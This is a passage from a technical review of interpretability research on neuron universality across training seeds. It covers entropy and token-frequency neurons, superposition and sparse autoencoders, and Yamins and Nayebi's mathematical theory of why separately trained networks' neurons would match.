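Two later papers looked for entropy neurons in other settings. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that disabling these neurons switched models between relying on the prompt and relying on stored knowledge more often than disabling random neurons did. Shrinking all the scores equally can't change which token ranks first, so entropy neurons may also directly affect particular tokens.

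*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that a model has mostly the same entropy neurons before and after it is trained to follow instructions. The paper concludes that these neurons can't explain why the two versions differ in confidence. However, it compared the neurons' weights, and the same neurons could still be active to different degrees. The overlap also isn't evidence that neurons recur across seeds, because the second version starts from the weights of the first.

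### Token-frequency neurons

When a model is uncertain about the next token, a sensible prediction is to give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in text. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia-410M's predictions were closer to these frequencies when their entropy was higher. They then looked for neurons that control this tendency.

Let v be a vector with one entry per token, where each entry is the logarithm of the token's frequency minus the average of these logarithms. Adding a multiple of v to the scores favors common tokens over rare ones, or the reverse if the multiple is negative. For each last-layer neuron, the researchers set its activation to its average and measured how much the loss changed. They then restored the scores' component along v to its original value and measured the change in loss again. If a neuron's effect on the loss shrinks substantially after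 this correction, the neuron acts largely through v, and they call it a token-frequency neuron.

For example, neuron 23.417 moves the model's predictions toward the overall token frequencies when it is active. Surprisingly, it does so by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so moving toward the true frequencies means suppressing them.

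The researchers also found token-frequency neurons in Pythia-1B and GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons had a much larger effect on how close the predictions were to the overall token frequencies. GPT-2 Small's training text isn't public, so they estimated its token frequencies from OpenWebText.

### Attention-deactivation neurons

Some neurons act on attention heads instead of directly on the scores. A head's output at one position is

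o = W_O Σ_s A_s v_s

where v_s is the value vector from position s, and the attention weights A_s add up to 1. Heads often put most of their attention on the marker at the start of the passage. In GPT-2 Medium's model a, the median head's output from this marker is 19.4 times smaller than its average output from other tokens. Attending to the marker therefore turns the head down. If we treat the marker's contribution as zero, raising its share of attention from 50% to 90% cuts the head's output to a fifth, as long as the other tokens keep their relative shares.

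Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that control this with the score

h = w_outᵀ W_Qᵀ k

Here k is the marker's key, and W_Q is the matrix that computes the head's queries from the stream. A positive score means that activating the neuron should increase attention to the marker.

The highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 for head 0 of layer 5 was L4.3594. When the researchers removed its positive activations from only that head's input, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew. They called such neurons attention-deactivation neurons and also found neurons with the opposite effect. Three of their five additional examples are different neurons in layer 14 that act on the same head in layer 15.

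### Recurring roles and matched neurons

If one run had a late neuron that suppresses years and another had one that suppresses months, the role of suppression would recur but the neurons wouldn't match. The evidence from these studies differs by family:

| Family | Where the role appears | Role compared across seeds | Matched neurons shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and suppression | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi | Yes, in five GPT-2 Medium models | Yes |
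| Partition | GPT-2 Medium | No | Yes |
| Entropy | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B, LLaMA2 7B | No | No |
| Token-frequency | GPT-2 Small, Pythia | No | No |
| Attention-deactivation | GPT-2 Medium | No | No |

The matched neurons in the first two rows are universal neurons. In their conclusion, Gurnee and colleagues also list changing the entropy and controlling attention heads among the roles of universal neurons. But they demonstrate entropy neurons only in model a at each size, and attention-deactivation neurons only in model a of GPT-2 Medium. Separate training runs provide some further evidence for entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues and Baroni and colleagues found them in OpenAI's original GPT-2 models, while Gurnee and colleagues found them in replications. Entropy neurons appear in two separately trained models at each of the Small and Medium sizes, although the originals and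 replications differ in more than their seeds.

Even prediction or suppression neurons that are active on the same inputs could promote or suppress different tokens. We could check this by comparing W_U w_out between partners. The five GPT-2 models share a vocabulary, so each entry refers to the same token in all of them, and rotating a model's residual stream leaves the product unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues don't report this comparison. It would be less useful for entropy neurons, whose W_U w_out is nearly flat, but the activation correlations Gurnee and colleagues computed would show whether L23.945 has a close partner in the other four models.

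## How superposition lowers the measured match

Two networks can represent the same features and still have hardly any matching neurons, because each may mix the features differently. Some mixing is unavoidable under superposition, since a network has more features than neurons. Longon and colleagues worked out how much these differences in mixing lower the correlation between the networks' neurons, then tested whether separating the features reveals a better match.

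### The correlation between two mixtures

Suppose networks A and B represent the same features. Let z be the vector of feature values on an input, shifted and scaled so that each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and assume the features are uncorrelated. Then E[zzᵀ] is the identity matrix.

Each neuron is a weighted sum of features. If a_i holds the weights for neuron i of A and b_j the weights for neuron j of B, the neurons' activations are a_iᵀz and b_jᵀz. Correlation ignores scale, so we can give both weight vectors a length of 1, which gives both neurons a variance of 1. Their correlation is then

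ρ_ij = E[(a_iᵀz)(b_jᵀz)] = a_iᵀ E[zzᵀ] b_j = a_iᵀb_j

If the columns of A_a and A_b are these weight vectors, the table of correlations is A_aᵀA_b, which depends only on how the two networks mix the features.

Suppose a neuron in A carries a single feature, while a neuron in B mixes n features equally, including that one. Because b_j has length 1, each of its n weights is 1/√n, so the correlation is also 1/√n. If both neurons mix n features equally and share only one, the correlation is 1/n.

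| Features per mixed neuron (n) | One feature against n | n against n, one in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A threshold of 0.5 can therefore miss features that both networks represent. The 2015 experiment required a correlation above 0.5, so a single-feature neuron would match a neuron that mixes that feature with two others, but not one that mixes it with three. Under the GPT-2 studies' stricter rule, it would not match even a neuron that mixes that feature with one other if the baseline is 0.25.

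It is possible for every neuron to fail at once. Suppose that A has one neuron for features 1 and 2 and another for features 3 and 4, while B pairs feature 2 with 3 and feature 4 with 1. Each neuron in A then has a correlation of exactly 0.5 with each neuron in B, so none has a partner above 0.5, although both networks respond to all four features. (Neither network can tell apart two features that share a neuron in this example. In superposition proper, each feature has its own combination of neurons, so the network can still distinguish features if few are active at once.)

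Mixing features lowers the match only if the two networks mix them differently. Two neurons that combine the same ten features in the same proportions have a correlation of 1. The reduction is also small when one feature dominates. A neuron that gets 90% of its variance from one feature has a correlation of √0.9, or about 0.95, with a neuron for that feature alone.

A low correlation isn't evidence of superposition by itself, either. The calculation holds even when there are no more features than neurons, and its value of 0.71 for two features matches the earlier example of edge neurons, where B's axes were only rotated relative to A's.

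### When linear maps fail too

If B's axes are only rotated relative to A's, a linear map can recover B's activations from A's. When the networks have more features than neurons, a linear map may not be able to do this. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that linear regression and linear CKA, like neuron correlations, depend on how each network mixes its features.

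Suppose networks A and B each have m neurons and mix the same n features with independent random weights. A's neurons then span m of the n dimensions of feature space, so a linear map from A explains on average a fraction m/n of the variance of B's neurons. With 16 neurons and 64 features, that is 25%. Liu and colleagues' formula for CKA gives a similarly low score of about 0.20. Someone seeing these scores might conclude that the networks had learned mostly different features, the third outcome described at the start.

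Superposition can even make two networks that share fewer features score higher than two that share more. By the same calculation, two networks with 8 neurons each that represent the same 64 features would score 12.5%, while two networks with 32 neurons each that share only 32 of their 64 features would score 25%. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations using CKA.

The features may still be recoverable when the linear scores are low. According to a result from compressed sensing, if at most k of n features are active at once, a nonlinear method can recover them all from a random mixture of roughly k ln(n/k) neurons. Liu and colleagues confirmed this with pairs of small networks trained from different seeds to compress and then recover the same features. As the number of neurons fell, the linear match between the compressed activations worsened well before the networks could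 no longer recover the features.

But independent random weights are close to the worst case. Networks with the same architecture and training data might arrange their features similarly, which would raise the match. Liu and colleagues also note that some prominent features, such as faces, seem to reliably have dedicated neurons across individual animals and across species.

### Toy models with known features

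To find out whether training really leads to different arrangements, Longon and colleagues trained toy models on 64 artificial features. Each feature had a 10% chance of being active on any input, with a random value between 0 and 1. A model with 8, 16 or 32 neurons had to reconstruct all 64 values:

ẑ = W ReLU(Wᵀz) + b

Errors on the most important feature counted about nine times as much as those on the least important one. At each size, the researchers trained two models from different seeds. Because W connects features directly to neurons, they could see which features each model represented and how it arranged them.

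The two models shared more features as they got larger, and with 32 neurons each, both represented nearly all 64 features. But when the researchers compared the neurons' weights on the shared features, almost every neuron's best match in the other model had a correlation below 0.5, so the models had arranged the same features differently across their neurons.

The arrangements may still have been related. If the 32-neuron models had random weights on 64 features, a neuron's best match would typically be only about 0.26. Longon and colleagues don't report a rotated baseline, so a match below 0.5 could still reflect moderate agreement between the arrangements.

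They next tried to undo the mixing with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a list of numbers called latents. This list is usually longer than the list of activations, and most latents are zero on any given input. Ideally, each latent responds to a single feature, even if every neuron mixes several. But SAEs trained from different seeds also learn partly different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features recurred across seeds in SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B.

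Longon and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each toy model and computed soft-matching scores between the two sets of latents. In models with 16 or 32 neurons, the latents matched much better than the neurons had, and with 32 the score approached 1. In models with 8 neurons, the latents matched worse than the neurons.

They suspect that the score fell because the two 8-neuron models had few features in common. It may also have fallen because 8 neurons were too few for the SAEs to separate the features. On average, 6.4 features are active at once, so the compressed-sensing rule gives a required size of about 6.4 × ln(10), or 15 neurons, which is between the 8 neurons that failed and the two larger sizes that succeeded. The rule is rough, though, and a model that represented only half of the features would need only about half as many neurons.

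Latents might match better than neurons only because they are more numerous and sparser. To test this, the researchers matched the latents of an untrained SAE on one model with the trained latents of the other. Only one side of this comparison was random, so it doesn't show how well two untrained SAEs would match each other. The toy models allow a more direct check because their true features are known. In every toy model, the trained latents correlated better with those features than the neurons did.

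### ImageNet classifiers

Longon and colleagues repeated the comparison with two kinds of ImageNet classifier, the convolutional ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They trained two networks of each kind from different seeds, trained SAEs on a middle layer and a deep layer, and computed the scores on 50,000 validation images.

| Network | Layer | Soft-matching score of latents relative to original coordinates |
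|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Middle | Lower |
| ResNet50 | Deep | Higher |
| ViT-B/16 | Middle | Higher |
| ViT-B/16 | Deep | Higher, with a larger gain |

The paper gives the sizes of these changes only in a chart. Longon and colleagues suggest that deep layers contain rarer and more complex features, which are better suited to superposition. The features in ResNet50's middle layer may already be fairly separate, in which case the SAE's reconstruction errors would lower the match more than separating the features further would raise it.

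The transformer results are weak evidence about neurons because the original coordinates in that comparison are MLP outputs, which we would expect to match poorly even without superposition. Only the ResNet50 coordinates correspond to neurons, and in that model the latents matched better than the neurons in one layer and worse in the other.

The researchers also used linear regression to predict one network's original coordinates. This generally worked better with the other network's SAE latents as inputs than with its original coordinates. But when they predicted latents from latents, the scores were lower than when they predicted original coordinates from original coordinates, except in the 32-neuron toy models. They suspect that errors from the two SAEs add up.

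In a separate test on brain scans of a person viewing photographs, replacing a classifier's activations with SAE latents improved predictions of the brain's responses by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer. Results for three other people were similar. These gains show that latents can be better predictors than activations, but they don't measure one-to-one matching.

Liu and colleagues compared the vision models DINO and CLIP and also found that latents usually gave better linear predictions than raw activations. However, they trained the SAEs jointly, so each model's latents had to help reconstruct the other model's activations. This gave the latents an advantage over the raw activations.

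We can't list the true features of a real classifier as we can for a toy model, so Longon and colleagues acknowledge that their SAEs might have constructed new representations instead of recovering features from superposition. The toy models show that different arrangements can hide shared features, but it is uncertain how much of the mismatch between real networks has this cause.

### Are neurons the wrong unit?

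Gurnee and colleagues treat the small share of universal neurons (1% to 5%) as evidence against using neurons as units of explanation. Superposition would explain the low share, and it would be a reason to study SAE latents instead.

But latents don't always recur across seeds either, which is a problem if units have to recur to be worth studying. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs from different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close counterpart in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is a far higher rate than for neurons, but the test was easier because every SAE was trained on the same copy of GPT-2. The latents that rarely reappeared still spanned similar subspaces in each run, as the neurons of different networks often do.

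Several studies from 2026 instead measure how well neurons explain a single model. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons, chooses between singular and plural verbs. They kept the most influential neurons, set the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, counting a neuron separately at each position in the text.

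Arora and colleagues used a better method to estimate each unit's influence and closed the gap in size between neuron circuits and SAE-latent circuits, which had seemed smaller. Neurons also have the advantage of being the model's own parts, whereas an SAE always leaves some activations unexplained. The verb task is narrow, though, so this result doesn't show that neurons work as well for everything a model does.

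Shilov and colleagues searched more broadly, using ten million prompts to find groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that were often influential together. They tested the groups on ten million more prompts. In the main tests, as with the six neurons that act after "an", removing a group had to disrupt the prediction, and keeping the group while removing almost all the other MLP neurons in its layers had to preserve it.

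Groups of up to 128 neurons passed for at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. They passed for at least twelve layers on 3.3% of prompts. Many groups completed common phrases or suppressed particular words. Most predictions remained unexplained, but the search could have missed groups because it examined only the last position of each prompt and depended on the choice of data and settings.

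In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata goes further and rejects superposition as the main explanation for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata argues that neurons usually start with one job and then take on related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might think they were unrelated.

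A neuron's poles are the positive and negative sides of its activation. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, using later improvements to its architecture. The original InceptionV1 is an image classifier that supplied some of the best-known polysemantic neurons. At least 99% of the new version's last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. If this result holds, some of the evidence for superposition came from flaws in one architecture.

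*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measures this more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of neurons, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. Some neurons were still genuinely polysemantic.

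The sparsity result looks less favorable to neurons across a wider range of models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Fully explaining one prediction would therefore involve more neurons in a larger model, even if each neuron were easy to describe.

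### Why useful neurons need not recur

A neuron can help explain a model if it does something consistent in that model, even if it doesn't recur in other training runs. To recur, it needs a counterpart in those runs with nearly the same activations.

Suppose A has one neuron for cars, while B has separate neurons for four kinds of car. If the four kinds are equally common and uncorrelated, A's neuron has a correlation of 1/√4, or 0.50, with each of B's. None of these five neurons is polysemantic in the usual sense, and all would be easy to describe, but none correlates above 0.5 with any neuron in the other network. Cammarata reports this kind of splitting in InceptionV1, where larger versions replaced a general car neuron with more specific ones. Networks trained from different seeds might also divide a subject differently.

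Minor roles can also lower the correlation. If two neurons have the same main role, but 40% of each one's variance comes from minor roles that the other lacks, their correlation is 0.6. Subtracting a baseline of 0.25 leaves an excess correlation of 0.35.

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3%. Correlation also counts the weaker activations in between. If two neurons with normally distributed activations matched perfectly in those extremes and were unrelated elsewhere, their correlation would be only about 0.32. Most of Gurnee and colleagues' non-universal neurons had roughly normally distributed activations before the nonlinearity, so comparing only extreme activations might reveal matches that their method missed.

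Matching by activations can also miss neurons with similar effects. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A second training run might use a separate neuron for each context. All three neurons would promote "John", but each of the second run's neurons would fire in only one of the two contexts, so neither would closely match the first run's neuron by activations.

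Gurnee and colleagues' result is therefore a stronger objection to reusing neuron descriptions across models than to using neurons to explain one model. If few neurons recur, researchers have to describe most of them again for every new training run. Tigges and colleagues use AI agents to write the descriptions, which could make that repetition practical.

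## A mathematical account of why neurons would match

In *Contravariance Theory*, published in August 2026, Yamins and Nayebi offer a reason why separately trained networks would have matching neurons. They prove that if two networks agree up to a linear map both just before and just after a layer's nonlinearity, the neurons that do useful work in that layer must match one to one. Trained networks agree only roughly, and the theory doesn't yet predict how many of their neurons will match.

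The name comes from an informal idea that Cao and Yamins (2021) set out in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. For a network of fixed size, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two networks that solve a hard task are more likely to resemble each other.

### Weak and strong alignment

The theory compares pre-activations, the values of a layer's neurons just before the nonlinearity. Let z_A and z_B be the vectors of pre-activations in the same layer of networks A and B. The layers are weakly aligned if a matrix T and a vector of constants a satisfy

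z_B = T z_A + a

for every input in the data. The map must be injective, meaning that it never sends two different vectors to the same place. This stops it from discarding information.

The layers are strongly aligned if, in addition, each neuron in A has its own partner in B whose pre-activation is a constant multiple of its own. For ReLU, the multiplier can be any number except zero. For softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), a smooth relative of ReLU, the multiplier must be 1.

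A ReLU neuron is "used" if its pre-activation is positive for some inputs in the data and negative for others, and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. A neuron whose pre-activation is never positive contributes nothing, and one whose pre-activation is always positive contributes only a linear term, so neither adds any nonlinearity. Neurons whose pre-activations cross zero in exactly the same place count as one.

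### The kink argument

For ReLU, the proof follows the places where a network's response bends:

1. A ReLU neuron's output is flat while its pre-activation is negative and rises once it is positive. The output therefore has a kink where the pre-activation is zero.
2. If the neuron is used, the next layer's pre-activations have a kink there too. Away from such places, they change in a straight line.
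3. An affine map can't create a kink, and an injective affine map can't erase one.
4. If A and B are weakly aligned both before and after the nonlinearity, their kinks must therefore occur at exactly the same points.
5. Each neuron's kink lies along a flat boundary, which is a line when there are two pre-activations. B has only finitely many boundaries, so one of them must coincide with the boundary of A's neuron over some stretch.
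6. Two affine functions that are zero along the same flat boundary are multiples of each other, so the two neurons match.

Suppose A's two neurons have pre-activations z₁ and z₂, while B's have z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. The layers are weakly aligned before the nonlinearity, but their axes are 45 degrees apart. If we hold z₂ at 0.5 and move z₁ through zero, the ReLU outputs are:

| z₁ | A's outputs | B's outputs |
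|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | (0, 0.5) | (0.3, 0) |
| 0 | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) |
| 0.2 | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.7, 0) |

B's middle output is the average of its other two outputs, but A's is not, because that average would be (0.1, 0.5). B's middle pre-activation in the next layer will also be the average of its neighbors, whatever weights that layer has. A's won't be, as long as its next layer gives the first neuron a nonzero weight. An injective affine map preserves this difference, so the two networks can't be weakly aligned after the nonlinearity. B's kinks are at z₁ = −0.5 and z₁ = 0.5, where A has none.

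Softplus is smooth and curves everywhere, most sharply at zero. Along a straight line through the space of pre-activations, the second derivative of each neuron's output is a bump whose width and position depend on the neuron's weights and bias. Yamins and Nayebi use Fourier transforms to show that two sums of such bumps can be equal only if the individual bumps match.

### How many neurons must match

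Theorem 1 states that if A and B are exactly weakly aligned before and after the nonlinearity, every used neuron in A has its own matching neuron in B. To turn this into a fraction, let d be the layer's width. Let m be the smallest number of used neurons in that layer with which any network of the same architecture could do the task as well as A. Then

matched fraction ≥ m/d

For example, if a layer has 1,000 neurons and the task requires at least 600, then at least 60% must match. If the layer has 10,000 neurons and the task still requires at least 600, only 6% are guaranteed to match.

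The bound is only a minimum. If A uses 9,000 of its 10,000 neurons, Theorem 1 implies that all 9,000 have partners. Extra width weakens the guarantee, but a used neuron can lack a partner only if the linear agreement between the networks is imperfect.

### When the agreement is only approximate

A second theorem allows for errors. Let ω₁ and ω₂ be the root-mean-square errors of the best affine maps before and after the nonlinearity, and let ‖W‖ be the most that B's next-layer weights can stretch a vector. The fraction of neurons that match with a score of at least θ satisfies

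matched fraction ≥ m/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d)

The score θ is 1 for a perfect match. For pre-activations that average zero, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and a score of 0.9 to a correlation of 0.98. The constant κ measures how much error a mismatched neuron must cause. It depends on θ and the family of networks being compared.

Suppose that m/d is 0.6, d is 1,000 and the squared term is 25. If κ is 0.5, the theorem guarantees that half of the neurons match. If κ is 0.1, the right-hand side is −1.9, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi prove that κ is above zero but don't calculate it for any architecture, so we can't yet compare the bound with measured match rates.

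An invented task shows that κ can become very small in wide layers. Two networks must compute x₁² + x₂², where both inputs are between −1 and 1. Network A approximates each square with a curve of 20 straight pieces, formed by 20 ReLU neurons. Network B does the same for the squares of (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which also add up to x₁² + x₂². Weak alignment holds exactly between the networks before the nonlinearity, and their outputs never differ by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 2. Doubling the number of neurons cuts that difference to a quarter.

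Yet none of A's neurons matches any of B's. As with the edge neurons described earlier, their correlation is only 0.71 in absolute value if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and mixing more inputs would lower it further. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed family of networks and doesn't cover how κ changes as width grows. The task also makes mismatches unusually likely, because rotating its inputs doesn't change the answer. But any smooth function has the same basic problem, because it has no kinks and so a wide network may have some freedom in where it puts its own.

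### Carrying agreement back from the last layer

Theorem 1 assumes linear agreement between networks. Yamins and Nayebi also give a possible explanation for this agreement, which they call the zippering theorem. The theorem starts with two networks that are weakly aligned at the last layer, as networks with the same outputs would be.

Each pre-activation in the last layer is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, plus a constant. Weak alignment therefore gives two ways to write the same function, one using A's neurons and one using B's. If every neuron contributes a kink that no other neuron in its layer shares, the two sums can be equal only if their neurons match. The previous layer is then strongly aligned, so the same argument applies to the layer before it, and so on back through the network.

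This requires stronger conditions than Theorem 1. The networks must be minimal, which roughly means that each neuron in a layer makes a distinct contribution. In deeper layers, a neuron's pre-activation also has kinks from earlier layers, so the proof relies on the new kinks that each layer adds. For ReLU, it assumes that all the new kinks of one neuron in A belong to a single neuron in B. Yamins and Nayebi concede that this assumption is blunt and suspect there is a better way to handle ReLU.

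Even minimal networks can violate the theorem in special cases. Let σ be softplus, choose any number η, and let c = σ(η). Then for every t,

σ(η − σ(t)) + σ(η − σ(c − t)) = c

One network can use the first term, and another can use c minus the second. The two networks give the same output with different neurons in the middle. ChatGPT-5.5-Pro, which helped with several of the proofs, took hours to find this example. In a small network with 15 parameters, the construction leaves only 12 free, because it requires one weight to be exactly −1 and two to be exactly 0. Weights drawn at random would essentially never meet these conditions.

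Trained weights aren't random draws, however. Weight decay, for instance, pushes weights toward zero. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why training would favor the exceptions, but they leave the question open.

Small differences at the last layer can also grow on the way back. In the approximate version of the theorem, each layer may multiply the error by a constant L. If the error at the last layer is e, the matched fraction k layers earlier is at least

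1 − e²L²ᵏ / ((1 − θ)²d)

for ReLU networks with suitably scaled pre-activations, provided that the error stays small enough. With e = 0.1, L = 3, θ = 0.9 and d = 1,000, the guarantees are:

| Layers back from the last | Minimum share matched |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% |
| 2 | 91.9% |
| 3 | 27.1% |
| 4 | None |

These constants are invented, and the real ones are unknown. If the real ones are above 1, the theorem implies little about the early layers of a deep network. Image classifiers from different seeds agree best in their early layers, so that agreement probably has another source, such as the images themselves.

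*Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes the map between two minimal solutions as "at most linear in modern deep neural networks". The theorem is narrower because it also requires agreement at the last layer, particular nonlinearities, and weights outside the exceptional cases.

### How well trained networks agree linearly

Yamins and Nayebi leave tests of their bounds to future work, but they reproduce a measurement that Thobani and colleagues made in 2025 on networks similar to AlexNet, trained on ImageNet from different seeds. Linear maps between the networks fit fairly well before each nonlinearity, much worse after it, and better again at the next layer's pre-activations. The word "zippering" comes from this repeated drop and recovery in fit.

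They take the separation as a sign that the nonlinearities are used, arguing that perfect linear agreement after a nonlinearity would make it irrelevant, but networks can agree perfectly even when the nonlinearity matters. If B were a reordered copy of A, the two would agree perfectly after every nonlinearity, even if every neuron were used. Strong alignment with positive scaling would also preserve linear agreement, because ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z) for any positive α.

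The separation is therefore better evidence that many neurons don't match. We would expect this pattern if the two layers shared a subspace but used different axes. It isn't conclusive, because when a neuron is mostly off, a small error before the ReLU can become large relative to the output. The improvement at the next layer suggests that later weights filter out much of the difference between the networks.

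Kapoor and colleagues' comparison of ImageNet classifiers also suggests that not all neurons are strongly aligned. If they were, reordering the neurons would match the networks about as well as a general linear map, but it did worse. Yamins and Nayebi count the study's above-chance permutation scores as support for their theory, and the scores do fit a weak version of it, in which some neurons match and others don't. They also suggest that researchers needn't worry much about which similarity measure is best, because on hard enough tasks, networks that match under loose measures also match under strict ones. But the measures often disagree widely for the networks tested so far, which is a sign that the theorem's conditions don't hold.

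Even a high linear score can hide poor agreement, because low-variance dimensions barely affect measures that weight dimensions by variance. Discussing artificial networks and brains, Mineault (2026) points out in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that a small shared core can therefore coexist with many dimensions specific to one network. The position of a neuron's kink depends on every dimension the neuron reads, so agreement on the core alone wouldn't fix it.

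Imperfect agreement should affect some neurons more than others. The size of a neuron's kink is proportional to the length of its incoming weights times the length of its outgoing weights, so a mismatch between neurons with large weights causes more error. This would fit Gurnee and colleagues' finding that universal neurons in GPT-2 have unusually large weights. Their finding that universal neurons rarely fire fits less well. Errors on few tokens add little to the average error, so the theory gives less reason to expect rarely active neurons to match.

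### Extra width, redundancy and hard tasks

Unused neurons seem very unlikely to explain the low match rates without any failure of linear agreement. In GPT-2 Medium, 1.23% of neurons are universal, or about 50 in an average layer of 4,096, so nearly all of the other 4,046 or so would have to be dispensable. But the Gemma 3 models described in the previous section needed more than a fifth of their neurons on each token, and different tokens can need different neurons.

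This is only indirect evidence about m, because m depends on the best that any network of the architecture could do. A small network trained from scratch might need far fewer neurons than a pruned one. Yamins and Nayebi argue that m/d is probably moderate or high in practice, because larger language models keep achieving lower losses and so seem to use their extra capacity. If no narrower network could reach a model's loss, m would have to exceed the narrower width. But a narrow network's failure to reach that loss in training doesn't establish this, since a better set of weights may still exist. Pruning and retraining can give an upper bound on m, but a lower bound is much harder to establish.

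Duplicate neurons can't explain the GPT-2 results either, because Gurnee and colleagues let several neurons share the same partner. Dead neurons do lower the highest possible match rate where they are common, as in the early layers of large OPT models.

Redundancy can also affect matching indirectly. A network with more neurons than it needs can compute the same function using different sets of neurons, as in the x₁² + x₂² example. Small errors in the linear agreement then allow large differences between neurons. Extra width and imperfect agreement could together produce low match rates even if neither would alone.

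The theory also predicts that harder tasks produce better matches in networks of the same size, because they require more of the neurons. Kapoor and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the original axes generally had a larger advantage over rotated ones on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, than on CIFAR-100, which has 100. However, the two datasets differ in more than difficulty, so this is only weak evidence for the prediction.

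Yamins and Nayebi cite a more direct experiment by Huang and colleagues (2025) on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. On harder tasks, networks trained from different seeds had more similar internal dynamics but more different weights. This is consistent with the theory, since reordering and rescaling neurons changes the weights without changing the computation. But the dynamics could also be similar if the networks shared a subspace and their neurons lay along different axes within it, so the experiment doesn't test whether individual neurons match.

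### GELU and transformers

GPT-2 uses GELU, which the proofs don't cover. Yamins and Nayebi expect Theorem 1 to extend to it, because GELU neurons also leave a distinctive curve near zero. They are less sure about zippering, because GELU dips slightly below zero before it rises. Two different pre-activations can therefore produce the same output, which makes it harder to work backward. GPT-2 also computes GELU with a tanh-based approximation, which they say needs a separate analysis. Their list of likely extensions doesn't include the gated neurons in newer models such as Llama.

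According to the theory, if two transformers with ReLU or softplus are weakly aligned at the input and output of an MLP block, the neurons used in that block must match. Under similar conditions, whole attention heads must match in what they attend to and what they output, although the coordinates inside them need not. The models' residual streams can agree up to a linear map without their coordinates matching, so the theory doesn't conflict with studies that found little or no special agreement between those coordinates.

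Imperfect agreement in the residual stream is a plausible cause of the low match among GPT-2's MLP neurons. These neurons take the normalized stream as input, so if two models' streams don't agree linearly, their pre-activations generally won't either. In Nelson and colleagues' comparison of two Pythia-160M seeds, even the best linear map between the streams fell well short of the exact agreement that Theorem 1 requires.
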